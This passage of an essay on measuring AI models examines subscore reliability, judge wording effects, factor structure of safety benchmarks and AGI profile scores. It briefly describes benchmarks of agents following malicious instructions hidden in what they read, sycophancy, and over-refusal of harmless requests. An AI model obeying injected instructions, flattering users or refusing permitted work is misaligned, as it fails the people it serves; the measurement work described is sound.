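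The three large differences are harder to dismiss, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell give no intervals for them. Could they come from noisy subscores? Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability can look like disagreement between methods, and the study doesn't report reliabilities. But the published figures set a rough limit. If errors in different categories are unrelated, a subscore can't correlate with another score more closely than the square root of its own reliability. Privacy correlates at 0.685 with the other categories in its benchmark, so its reliability should be at least

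$$0.685^2\approx0.47$$

Two privacy subscores with this reliability would correlate at about 0.47 if they measured the same thing. They correlate at 0.29, which implies a disattenuated correlation of at most 0.29/0.47, or about 0.62. The same calculation gives at most 0.65 for political campaigning and 0.75 for hate, harassment and violence. These limits are very approximate because there are so few models, and one anomalous benchmark could lower an average. Still, noise within the subscores probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

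Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label, so they treat the results as exploratory. "Hate, harassment and violence" is an especially broad label. One benchmark might contain mostly requests for racist jokes and another mostly requests for threats, and a model could reasonably treat these differently. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of a trait disagree: neither measures it well, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. The third seems plausible for privacy, since refusing to reveal a person's address and refusing to explain how surveillance works may be separate tendencies. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

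A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern for bias in 53 models from 31 families. Gender scores from two different benchmarks correlated less closely than gender and race scores from the same benchmark, the opposite of what we would expect if "gender bias" were a consistent trait. This makes it less likely that the failures in the smaller study are specific to its 13 models.

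### How the scorer affects a category score

Two benchmarks can give different results for the same category because their prompts or scorers differ. In the crossed study, changing the scorer moved unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did, but only for eight of the 13 models.

The order of the models changed with the combination of prompts and scorer, mostly in the middle of the ranking. A finance model from WiroAI moved across nine of the 13 ranks. A uniformly harsher scorer would have kept the order the same and mattered only for a fixed threshold, such as "unsafe on fewer than 10% of privacy requests".

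JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most stable unsafe rates across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold and specific criteria. Another reason may be that it marks few replies as unsafe, which leaves less room for the rate to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is also very consistent because it marks almost every reply as unsafe, so consistency alone is not a good reason to recommend a scorer.

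Khan and Hadfield-Menell also read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and sorted them into four types. Privacy comes up in all four. Some prompts ask how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, and some scorers penalise any substantial explanation while others penalise only usable steps. Other prompts ask how someone might react if a company collected their travel history without consent, and scorers differ on whether discussing this is unsafe at all. So differences in scoring probably explain part of the poor agreement on privacy. We can't tell how much, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't state which scorers they used for the category correlations.

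Judges disagree more in some categories than in others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that several judges were fairly close on violence, but that Anthropic's Haiku marked most replies about regulated fields as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. This may help explain why financial advice had the lowest convergent correlation of the seven near-ties.

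### Rewording the judge's instructions

Even one judge can give very different results depending on its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same replies to HarmBench's 400 requests with 12 versions of the judge instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour, but some told the judge to check each claim separately, and some gave it the role of an expert. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Among versions with the same structure and role, rewording alone changed it by up to 20.1 percentage points.

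The effect was concentrated in one category:

| HarmBench category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Gap between highest and lowest wording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical or biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

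Averaged over the six models, the total harmful rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a gap of about 12 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so its 39.6-point gap could account for about 10 of those 12 points. Zhang thinks judges struggle to decide whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful. The shared definition probably makes this harder, because "actionable information" fits a poison recipe much better than a passage from a novel.

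The harassment rate was the same under every wording because the judge never marked a reply to those requests as harmful. Models that complied more often might produce just as much disagreement in that category. The cybercrime result is more reassuring, since its average rate was almost as high as copyright's and changing the wording shifted it by only 3.5 points. Zhang had no human ratings for comparison, so the study can't show which of the 12 versions is most accurate.

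Judges agree more when their criteria are more detailed. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt in its benchmark, DiagSafe, a separate list of harmful and acceptable behaviours. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.56–0.77 with general instructions to 0.83–0.86 with the lists. On 236 replies that people had also rated, the best judge's agreement with the human ratings rose from 87% to 95%.

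This makes DiagSafe's category scores more repeatable, but it doesn't make them comparable with another benchmark's. The judges agree partly because they all follow the same lists, and another team might write different ones. The lists also can't remove the error that comes from using a limited number of prompts. Three models with total unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9% had rates from 11.6% to 26.0% on radiological and nuclear requests. That was the largest gap in any of the 34 subcategories, which average about 100 prompts each. A rate near 20% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so some of this gap is probably due to chance.

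### Asking the same question 100 times

Most safety benchmarks collect one reply to each prompt, so a model that complies only occasionally can look safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) took five prompts from each of 18 categories in AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and policies. Four models, all now old, answered each prompt three times and then 100 times. Some categories with no failures at three replies per prompt had failures at 100, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness. No model had a low failure rate in all 18 categories.

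Suppose a model fails each of a category's five prompts 5% of the time. With one reply per prompt, the chance of seeing no failures is $0.95^5$, or 77%. With three replies per prompt it is 46%, and with 100 it is practically zero. Repeated sampling is therefore useful for a regulator who wants to know whether a model ever helps with a particular request.

Repetition should make the estimate of the average failure rate more precise without changing the average itself, but Broadwater's results change by more than added precision would explain. Gemma 3N scored 0.978 after three replies but failed 19.5% of the time after 100. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 after three and failed 7.8% of the time after 100. Part of the contrast comes from scoring, because a reply that neither refused nor gave harmful help earned half a point in the first comparison and counted as a full failure in the second. But applying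 the half-point rule to the 100 replies still gives Gemma only about 0.88. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so the size of this contrast is poor evidence for the value of repetition.

The definition of failure also changes how the two models compare. When only harmful replies count as failures, Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding replies that didn't clearly refuse raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish lowers it to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced much more gibberish than Gemma.

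Repeating prompts can't make up for having too few of them either. Broadwater's shorter paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that failures were concentrated on a small share of prompts, some of which failed every time. If replies to the same prompt correlate at 0.7, the formula for overlapping mathematics problems gives a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.7, or about 70. The 500 replies in a category, 100 to each of five prompts, would then provide about as much information as single replies to seven different prompts. They would measure behavior on those five prompts precisely but provide little evidence about fraud or privacy in general.

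### Reliable subscores and claims about a harm

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Haberman's criterion is at the reliability end, because its true subscore is defined for one benchmark and one scorer.

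A category's subscore can therefore agree well across benchmarks and still add nothing to the total score, or add value despite poor agreement. Privacy correlates less with the rest of its benchmark than fraud does, so a privacy subscore can add value at a lower reliability. By the same rough calculation as for leaderboard columns, privacy needs a reliability of about $\sqrt{0.685}=0.83$ and fraud needs about $\sqrt{0.813}=0.90$. Yet privacy has the worst agreement between benchmarks and fraud has some of the best.

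Suppose a developer reports a privacy subscore with a reliability of 0.95 on one benchmark. If true privacy scores on that benchmark and another correlate at 0.62, the subscore explains 0.95 × 0.62², or about 37%, of the variance in true privacy scores on the other benchmark. A high subscore would be good evidence that the model refuses the first benchmark's privacy requests, as judged by its scorer, but weak evidence that the model protects privacy.

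The narrower claim may be enough. A regulator worried about stalking could check whether the prompts cover tracking someone's phone and whether the scorer would catch a reply that explains how to do it. The broader claim requires results from at least two benchmarks with different prompts and scorers. For privacy, those results may well conflict, and the developer would then have to find which kinds of request the model handles badly.

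## What separates eight safety benchmarks

Developers and leaderboards often average several safety benchmarks into one score, which makes each benchmark a subscore, as on a capability leaderboard. But safety benchmarks can reward opposite behavior. A model that refuses almost everything does well on tests of harmful requests and badly on tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look dangerous).

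In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted an IRT model to each benchmark separately, so every AI model got eight ability estimates, and then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. On the frontier leaderboard of mostly capability benchmarks, a single dimension had accounted for 79%.

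| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Scorer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 438 |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (opposite end) | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity score | 817 |
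| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling risky health questions | String matching | 200 |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they rank models in nearly the same order. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

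The names of the last two factors don't fit their contents very well. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, yet neither is in the refusal factor. The factors may partly reflect how each scorer works, since language models judge all four benchmarks in the first factor, while string matching, which looks for fixed phrases in a reply, scores both benchmarks in the third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only the scorer that each benchmark prescribes, so their data can't separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of what the benchmark tests. Scoring all the replies to harmful requests with one judge would be a good test.

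The evidence for a third factor is also weaker than for a second. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to individual answers, adding a second ability improved predictions for held-out models about twice as much as adding a third. They are confident only that there are at least two dimensions.

### Averages that cancel out

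Suppose an evaluator averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard for two imaginary models:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 97% | 45% | 80% |
| Discerning | 82% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

The cautious model refuses nearly all harmful requests but also more than half of the harmless ones. The discerning model usually tells them apart. Their averages are equal because two of the three benchmarks reward refusal. If harmful and harmless requests had equal weight, the discerning model would lead 80% to 71%. In the full set of eight, five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal alone.

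The published correlations show how much information the average loses. If the three scores are on a common scale with a variance of 1, the correlation between OR-Bench-Hard and the average is

$$\frac{1-0.77-0.67}{\sqrt{3+2\,(0.89-0.77-0.67)}}=\frac{-0.44}{\sqrt{1.90}}=-0.32$$

The average therefore explains only about 10% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard scores, and models with higher averages tend to do slightly worse on it. OR-Bench-Hard would pass Haberman's criterion if its reliability were above about 0.61, and a benchmark with 1,318 items should easily exceed that.

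Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, so that refusing harmless requests raised it. The mean correlation between the three benchmarks rose from −0.18 to 0.78. When they estimated the average from 25 well-chosen items, the correlation between the estimated and actual order of the models rose from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed average precisely measures how strict a model is, but it would be a bad safety score because a model that refused everything would come first.

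Strictness alone also doesn't identify the models that are best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A correlation of −0.77 between OR-Bench-Hard and either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench leaves 41% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard unexplained, and a correlation of −0.67 leaves 55%. Some of that variance is error, but some comes from models that are unusually good or bad at making this distinction. Reporting both scores preserves that information.

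Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. A plain average of pass rates gives every failure the same weight regardless of severity, so a model can make up for giving weapon instructions by refusing to write insults.

### Agreement between tests of the same concept

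The eight benchmarks include several tests of refusal but only one of truthfulness. Desai and colleagues covered a wider range, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight of those benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems and grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure. They found that bias scores depended more on the benchmark than on the group targeted.

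Capability benchmarks for the same concept, such as reasoning or knowledge, consistently ranked models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between tests of the same concept were near or below zero. The pattern held for both older and newer models.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark better predicted individual answers on a pair of benchmarks. When both benchmarks covered the same concept, separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability pairs and 0.032 for safety pairs. The gain was 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark. This larger gain is compatible with the single strictness factor, because a shared ability in this analysis couldn't raise one score while lowering the other.

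The agreement between capability benchmarks isn't strong evidence for separate skills. Tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as closely as with other tests of reasoning, so general ability could explain most of the agreement. Safety benchmarks are more distinct from one another, but flaws in a benchmark can also make it distinct.

### What a low correlation can mean

Measurement error is probably only a minor cause of low correlations between benchmarks this long. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated TruthfulQA on the same models, the typical model's result changed on 25% of the questions. Over 817 questions, these changes mostly cancel out and add only about 1.2 percentage points of error to the score. On Do-Not-Answer, which has a more stable scorer, results changed on 2.8% of the items.

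Scorers can cause larger discrepancies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined AILuminate, a benchmark with 12 hazard categories, and attributed 43.8% of the variance in ratings to the choice of judge. This figure overstates the effect on correlations because it includes uniform differences in strictness. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular replies, which can change the models' ranking if those replies come disproportionately from certain models.

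Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or written answers graded by a language model, had more similar rankings. Format predicted the correlations better than concept did. When they classified format only by whether a language model was the judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher correlations.

Software around the model can also change how models rank. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work. One scaffold split each question into parts for several copies of the model and usually removed the answer options. On the same questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in this scaffold and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Two benchmarks with identical questions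 could therefore score these models differently because of the setup alone.

Two benchmarks may also disagree because they measure different things, which is the reason that justifies separate scores. Desai and colleagues don't treat low correlations as proof of bad design, since a concept such as bias may have several parts. But before treating a low correlation as evidence of separate traits, an evaluator should, where possible, correct it for unreliability and score both sets of replies by the same method.

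Large gaps within one model's profile are even weaker evidence, because some categories may be harder for every model. That could explain why *aiXamine* (2026) found an average gap of 47 points between models' best and worst categories in its jailbreak tests, which the paper takes as evidence that safety generalizes poorly between categories.

### How much of a safety score is capability?

A safety benchmark can be distinct from other safety benchmarks and still mostly repeat a model's general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for 26 chat models, all now old, and correlated it with safety benchmarks. Higher scores mean safer behavior in every row:

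| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 |
| BBQ (bias), questions with a clear answer | 0.77 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| BBQ (bias), ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. The capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general capability than two capability benchmarks typically did with each other. The truthfulness factor in the eight-benchmark study may therefore partly reflect capability, but that factor analysis included no capability benchmarks, so it couldn't test this.

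WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and models that know less get higher safety scores. Ren and colleagues rightly consider it hard to misuse for safetywashing, because more capable models do worse. But capability still predicts WMDP scores well. The correlation is −0.88, which is as informative as a positive correlation of the same size, and capability explains about 77% of the variance in the models' ranks. The benchmark therefore adds little for someone who only wants to rank models and already knows how capable they are. A regulator who wants to know whether a model has a particular kind of dangerous knowledge would still need it.

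Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

Desai and colleagues found that some of this overlap persists in a newer set of models. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. In one BBQ question, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Developers who report only BBQ accuracy may therefore be reporting reasoning ability as fairness.

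### Eighteen models and no safety factor

AI agents raise further problems because they can do harm by acting as well as by answering. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, the model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Eighteen models completed all of them except AgentDojo. Here are four of the 18, with higher scores meaning safer:

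| Model | Safe records correctly recognized (R-Judge) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and among the worst on the other two. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks.

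Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as if the scores were unrelated.

Wang and colleagues also ran parallel analysis on the 18 models. It kept no factors, so they make no claim about an underlying safety factor. This is sensible, because with so few models the analysis could easily miss a real one. Their finding that the benchmarks rank these particular models differently doesn't depend on this analysis. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) had already found low agreement between four such benchmarks, using 12 models.

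The overlap with capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored R-Judge. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly recognized correlated at only 0.16. F1 also has an embarrassing weakness. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

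$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.527}{1+0.527}=0.69$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, and all five can at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Two tests agreed better when they measured similar behavior. After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of jailbreak resistance across 19 models. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a claim about harmful compliance, not about safety in general. The interval is very wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

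### Would another set of benchmarks agree?

Generalizability theory extends reliability to several sources of error at once. Gringras used it to estimate how well a model's average on four benchmarks would generalize to similar benchmarks and scaffolds. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. If we ignore the smaller sources of error, the coefficient is

$$G\approx\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mb}^2/n_b}$$

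Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of consistent differences between models, $\sigma_{mb}^2$ is the variance from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others, and $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks. A value near 1 means a new set of benchmarks would rank the models in much the same way.

Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.25. The $\sigma_{mb}^2$ term made up 58.8% of the variance, which implies that consistent differences between models made up only about 5%. With twelve benchmarks, the formula gives about 0.5, close to Gringras's projection of 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Reaching 0.8 would take nearly 50 benchmarks.

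These figures are very uncertain because the main estimate is based on five models. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, and leaving out sycophancy raises $G$ to 0.58. Gringras concludes that the data can neither establish nor rule out a reliable overall score, and that this uncertainty is reason enough not to use such a score for release decisions.

The eight-benchmark study makes a low value more credible. Its benchmarks have a mean correlation of 0.10 across 134 models. If four benchmarks had that mean correlation, the reliability of their average would be

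$$\frac{4\times0.10}{1+3\times0.10}=0.31$$

This is close to Gringras's 0.25, even though the two studies used mostly different benchmarks. The mean of 0.10 is low partly because refusal and over-refusal scores tend to move in opposite directions. Adding more benchmarks of both kinds could make the average more repeatable, but the average still wouldn't distinguish a model that is cautious in general from one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

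## Ten-domain profiles that compare AI with people

A profile can also compare AI models with people instead of with each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper scores a model in ten domains and adds the results into an "AGI score" out of 100%.

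The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of mental tests. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. To prioritise breadth, Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10 points each, which they divide among narrower abilities.

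| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now dated. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models in August 2026.

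The zeros for memory storage attracted the most attention. The tests measure whether a model can recall things from earlier conversations, such as a shared grocery list or the ending of a novel draft it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of this ability perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model that can't keep learning has to relearn its context in every interaction.

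### A weakness that every model shares

Would a memory subscore have added value in Haberman's sense? In these invented results, four models and a sample of adults attempt 100 tasks in each of two domains:

| Test-taker | Reasoning tasks solved | Memory tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 3 |
| Model B | 80 | 2 |
| Model C | 70 | 3 |
| Model D | 60 | 2 |
| Average adult | 70 | 85 |

The models' memory scores differ by one task at most, while the standard error of each score is about 1.6 tasks. Nearly all the variation between models is error, so the memory subscore has near-zero reliability and is useless for ranking them. Yet every model scores more than 80 tasks below the average adult, a gap that sampling error can't explain. Haberman's criterion doesn't reflect this gap because it depends only on differences between test-takers.

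Factor analysis has the same limitation. As the ADeLe Team points out, an ability that most models share, or most lack, explains no variation between them and so never appears as a factor. Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", or very uneven by human standards, although the team thinks it is inconsistent to believe both. If all models were excellent at mathematics and very bad at remembering the previous day, and differed only in overall strength, a factor analysis would find one factor and every profile would still be jagged.

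### The G index

Robert Brennan, whose utility index gives the same decisions as Haberman's criterion, also devised an index that does count shared gaps. His G index is the share of the variation within observed profiles that comes from true scores:

$$G=\frac{A_T+M}{A_X+M}$$

$M$ is the variance of the subtests' averages, so it measures the unevenness that all test-takers share. $A_T$ measures how much individuals' true profiles differ in shape, and $A_X$ measures the same for observed profiles. Each is the mean variance of the subscores minus the mean of all entries in their covariance matrix.

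In the running example with 20 mathematics and 20 coding questions, each subscore has a true variance of 12 and an observed variance of 16, and their covariance is 9.6. Therefore

$$A_T=12-\frac{12+12+9.6+9.6}{4}=1.2,\qquad A_X=16-\frac{16+16+9.6+9.6}{4}=3.2$$

If models average the same in both subjects, $M$ is zero and $G$ is 1.2/3.2, or 0.38, the same as the reliability of the difference between the two subscores. If the coding average is instead four questions lower, each average is two questions from their midpoint, so $M$ is 4 and $G$ rises to 5.2/7.2, or 0.72. Both subscores still narrowly fail Haberman's criterion, because the differences between models haven't changed.

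Jiang and Raymond (2018), in *The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores*, simulated 108 combinations of reliability, correlation and difference between averages. $G$ ranged from 0.23 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.63, so profiles were seldom very reliable even by this standard. $G$ and the test for added value could disagree in either direction. $G$ was 0.77 for two subscores with a reliability of 0.85, a correlation of 0.90 and very different averages, although they never had added value. When the correlation was 0.80 and the averages were similar, the subscores had added value in 97% of the simulations, but $G$ was only 0.59.

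A health certification exam shows why the shared part can matter. People renewing a lapsed certificate scored 9 to 12 percentage points below recent graduates on four technical subtests, but only one point below on a subtest about dealing with patients and staff. $G$ was 0.71 for the returning group and 0.51 for the graduates. A training provider could reasonably tell the whole returning group to review the technical material.

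However, a high $G$ doesn't show that individual profiles are informative. If $M$ is large enough, $G$ approaches 1 even when every test-taker has the same strengths and weaknesses, in which case one average profile would describe everybody. $G$ also doesn't separate a real weakness from a subtest with harder questions.

### Human norms and their limits

Giving people the same questions helps distinguish between these explanations. In the invented table, adults score 85 on the memory tasks, so those tasks aren't unusually hard for people. Each domain's scale can then be based on how adults' scores are distributed.

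*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used tests normed on people. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. These scores are strong evidence that the models' abilities are uneven by human standards, but they are too close to the limits of the scale to track further progress. The paper therefore adds an "AIQ" scale based on the distribution of models' scores. This fixes the problem at the limits but hides weaknesses that models share, because the average model is average in every domain by definition.

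The high working-memory result looks inconsistent with GPT-5's 4 points out of 10, probably because the tests cover different things. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for holding text in memory, a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound. A human test that relies mostly on words and digits would miss those gaps, so any comparison needs to describe "working memory" more precisely.

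Their own profile doesn't place models within a distribution of human scores. A score of 100% means mastering every tested domain, which is more than they would expect of everyone with a college degree. Their sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would miss some of them. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to matching an ordinary adult.

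The definition also has no fixed number of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and leave each evaluator to grade models with the best tests available. They argue that this makes the definition more durable than a dataset, which developers can train on and which may cover an ability poorly. But two evaluators can therefore reach different scores, and the published totals have no error bars.

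Showing that models all fall far short of people takes fewer questions than ranking similar models. A model that fails all ten tasks in a domain has a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 28% for its pass rate. If adults pass 85% of the tasks, ten tasks are enough to show that the model is far behind them, but not nearly enough to tell whether the next model has improved from 5% to 15%.

The ten domains also overlap. GPT-4, as tested, couldn't process images or sound. It therefore lost 20 points in visual and auditory processing and another 8 in working memory, so one limitation accounts for at least 28 of its 73 missing points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another, so a reader who counts each low domain as a separate problem will overestimate how many things need fixing.

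### Do human categories fit AI?

These categories came from factor analysis of people's scores, so they describe abilities on which people differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that standardising a test on people doesn't show that it measures the same property in a machine. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) adds that such tests assume an adult human test-taker, while AI systems share neither our evolution nor our development. For example, a person who can retell a story they heard yesterday can usually also recall yesterday's conversation, but an AI assistant might be able to do only one, depending on what its software saves.

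Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also think tests of basic abilities expose weaknesses that models compensate for on harder tasks by using their strengths. For example, a model can hold a whole codebase in its context window (the text it can process at once) instead of learning it, or search the web instead of remembering facts.

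The case for using a list of human abilities is convincing if the question is whether AI can do everything people can. The list is a sensible checklist for that, however AI's abilities cluster. But a low score on a few memory tasks predicts failure on other memory tasks only if scores on those tasks are also correlated in AI models, and we can't establish that from data on people.

The zero for memory storage also depends on what evaluators count as part of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept looking up stored facts as a substitute for memory that learns from experience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, instead recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. An assistant that saves notes to a file might therefore fail the grocery-list test under the first rule but pass it under the second.

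### A total that penalises uneven profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. An AI with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the profile as well. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build this concern into the total with a family of averages:

$$\text{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

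Here $s_i$ is a domain score and $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The ordinary average has $p=1$. Near $p=0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, and at $p=-1$ low scores dominate. Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. (Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the total in the table above.)

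A score of zero would make every result at or below $p=0$ zero too, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This makes the measure extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. With Fourati's inputs, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 1% lifts its coherence score from 24% to about 36%. A further rise to 30%, which users would notice, lifts it only to about 55%. One lucky answer on a 100-task memory test could therefore raise the coherence score more than most real progress elsewhere.

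Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because easier puzzles would have raised the results without making GPT-5 any more general. The choice of average affects the total score much more than the equal weights do. If the two long-term memory domains counted as one, GPT-5's ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 61%.

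### Measuring jaggedness directly

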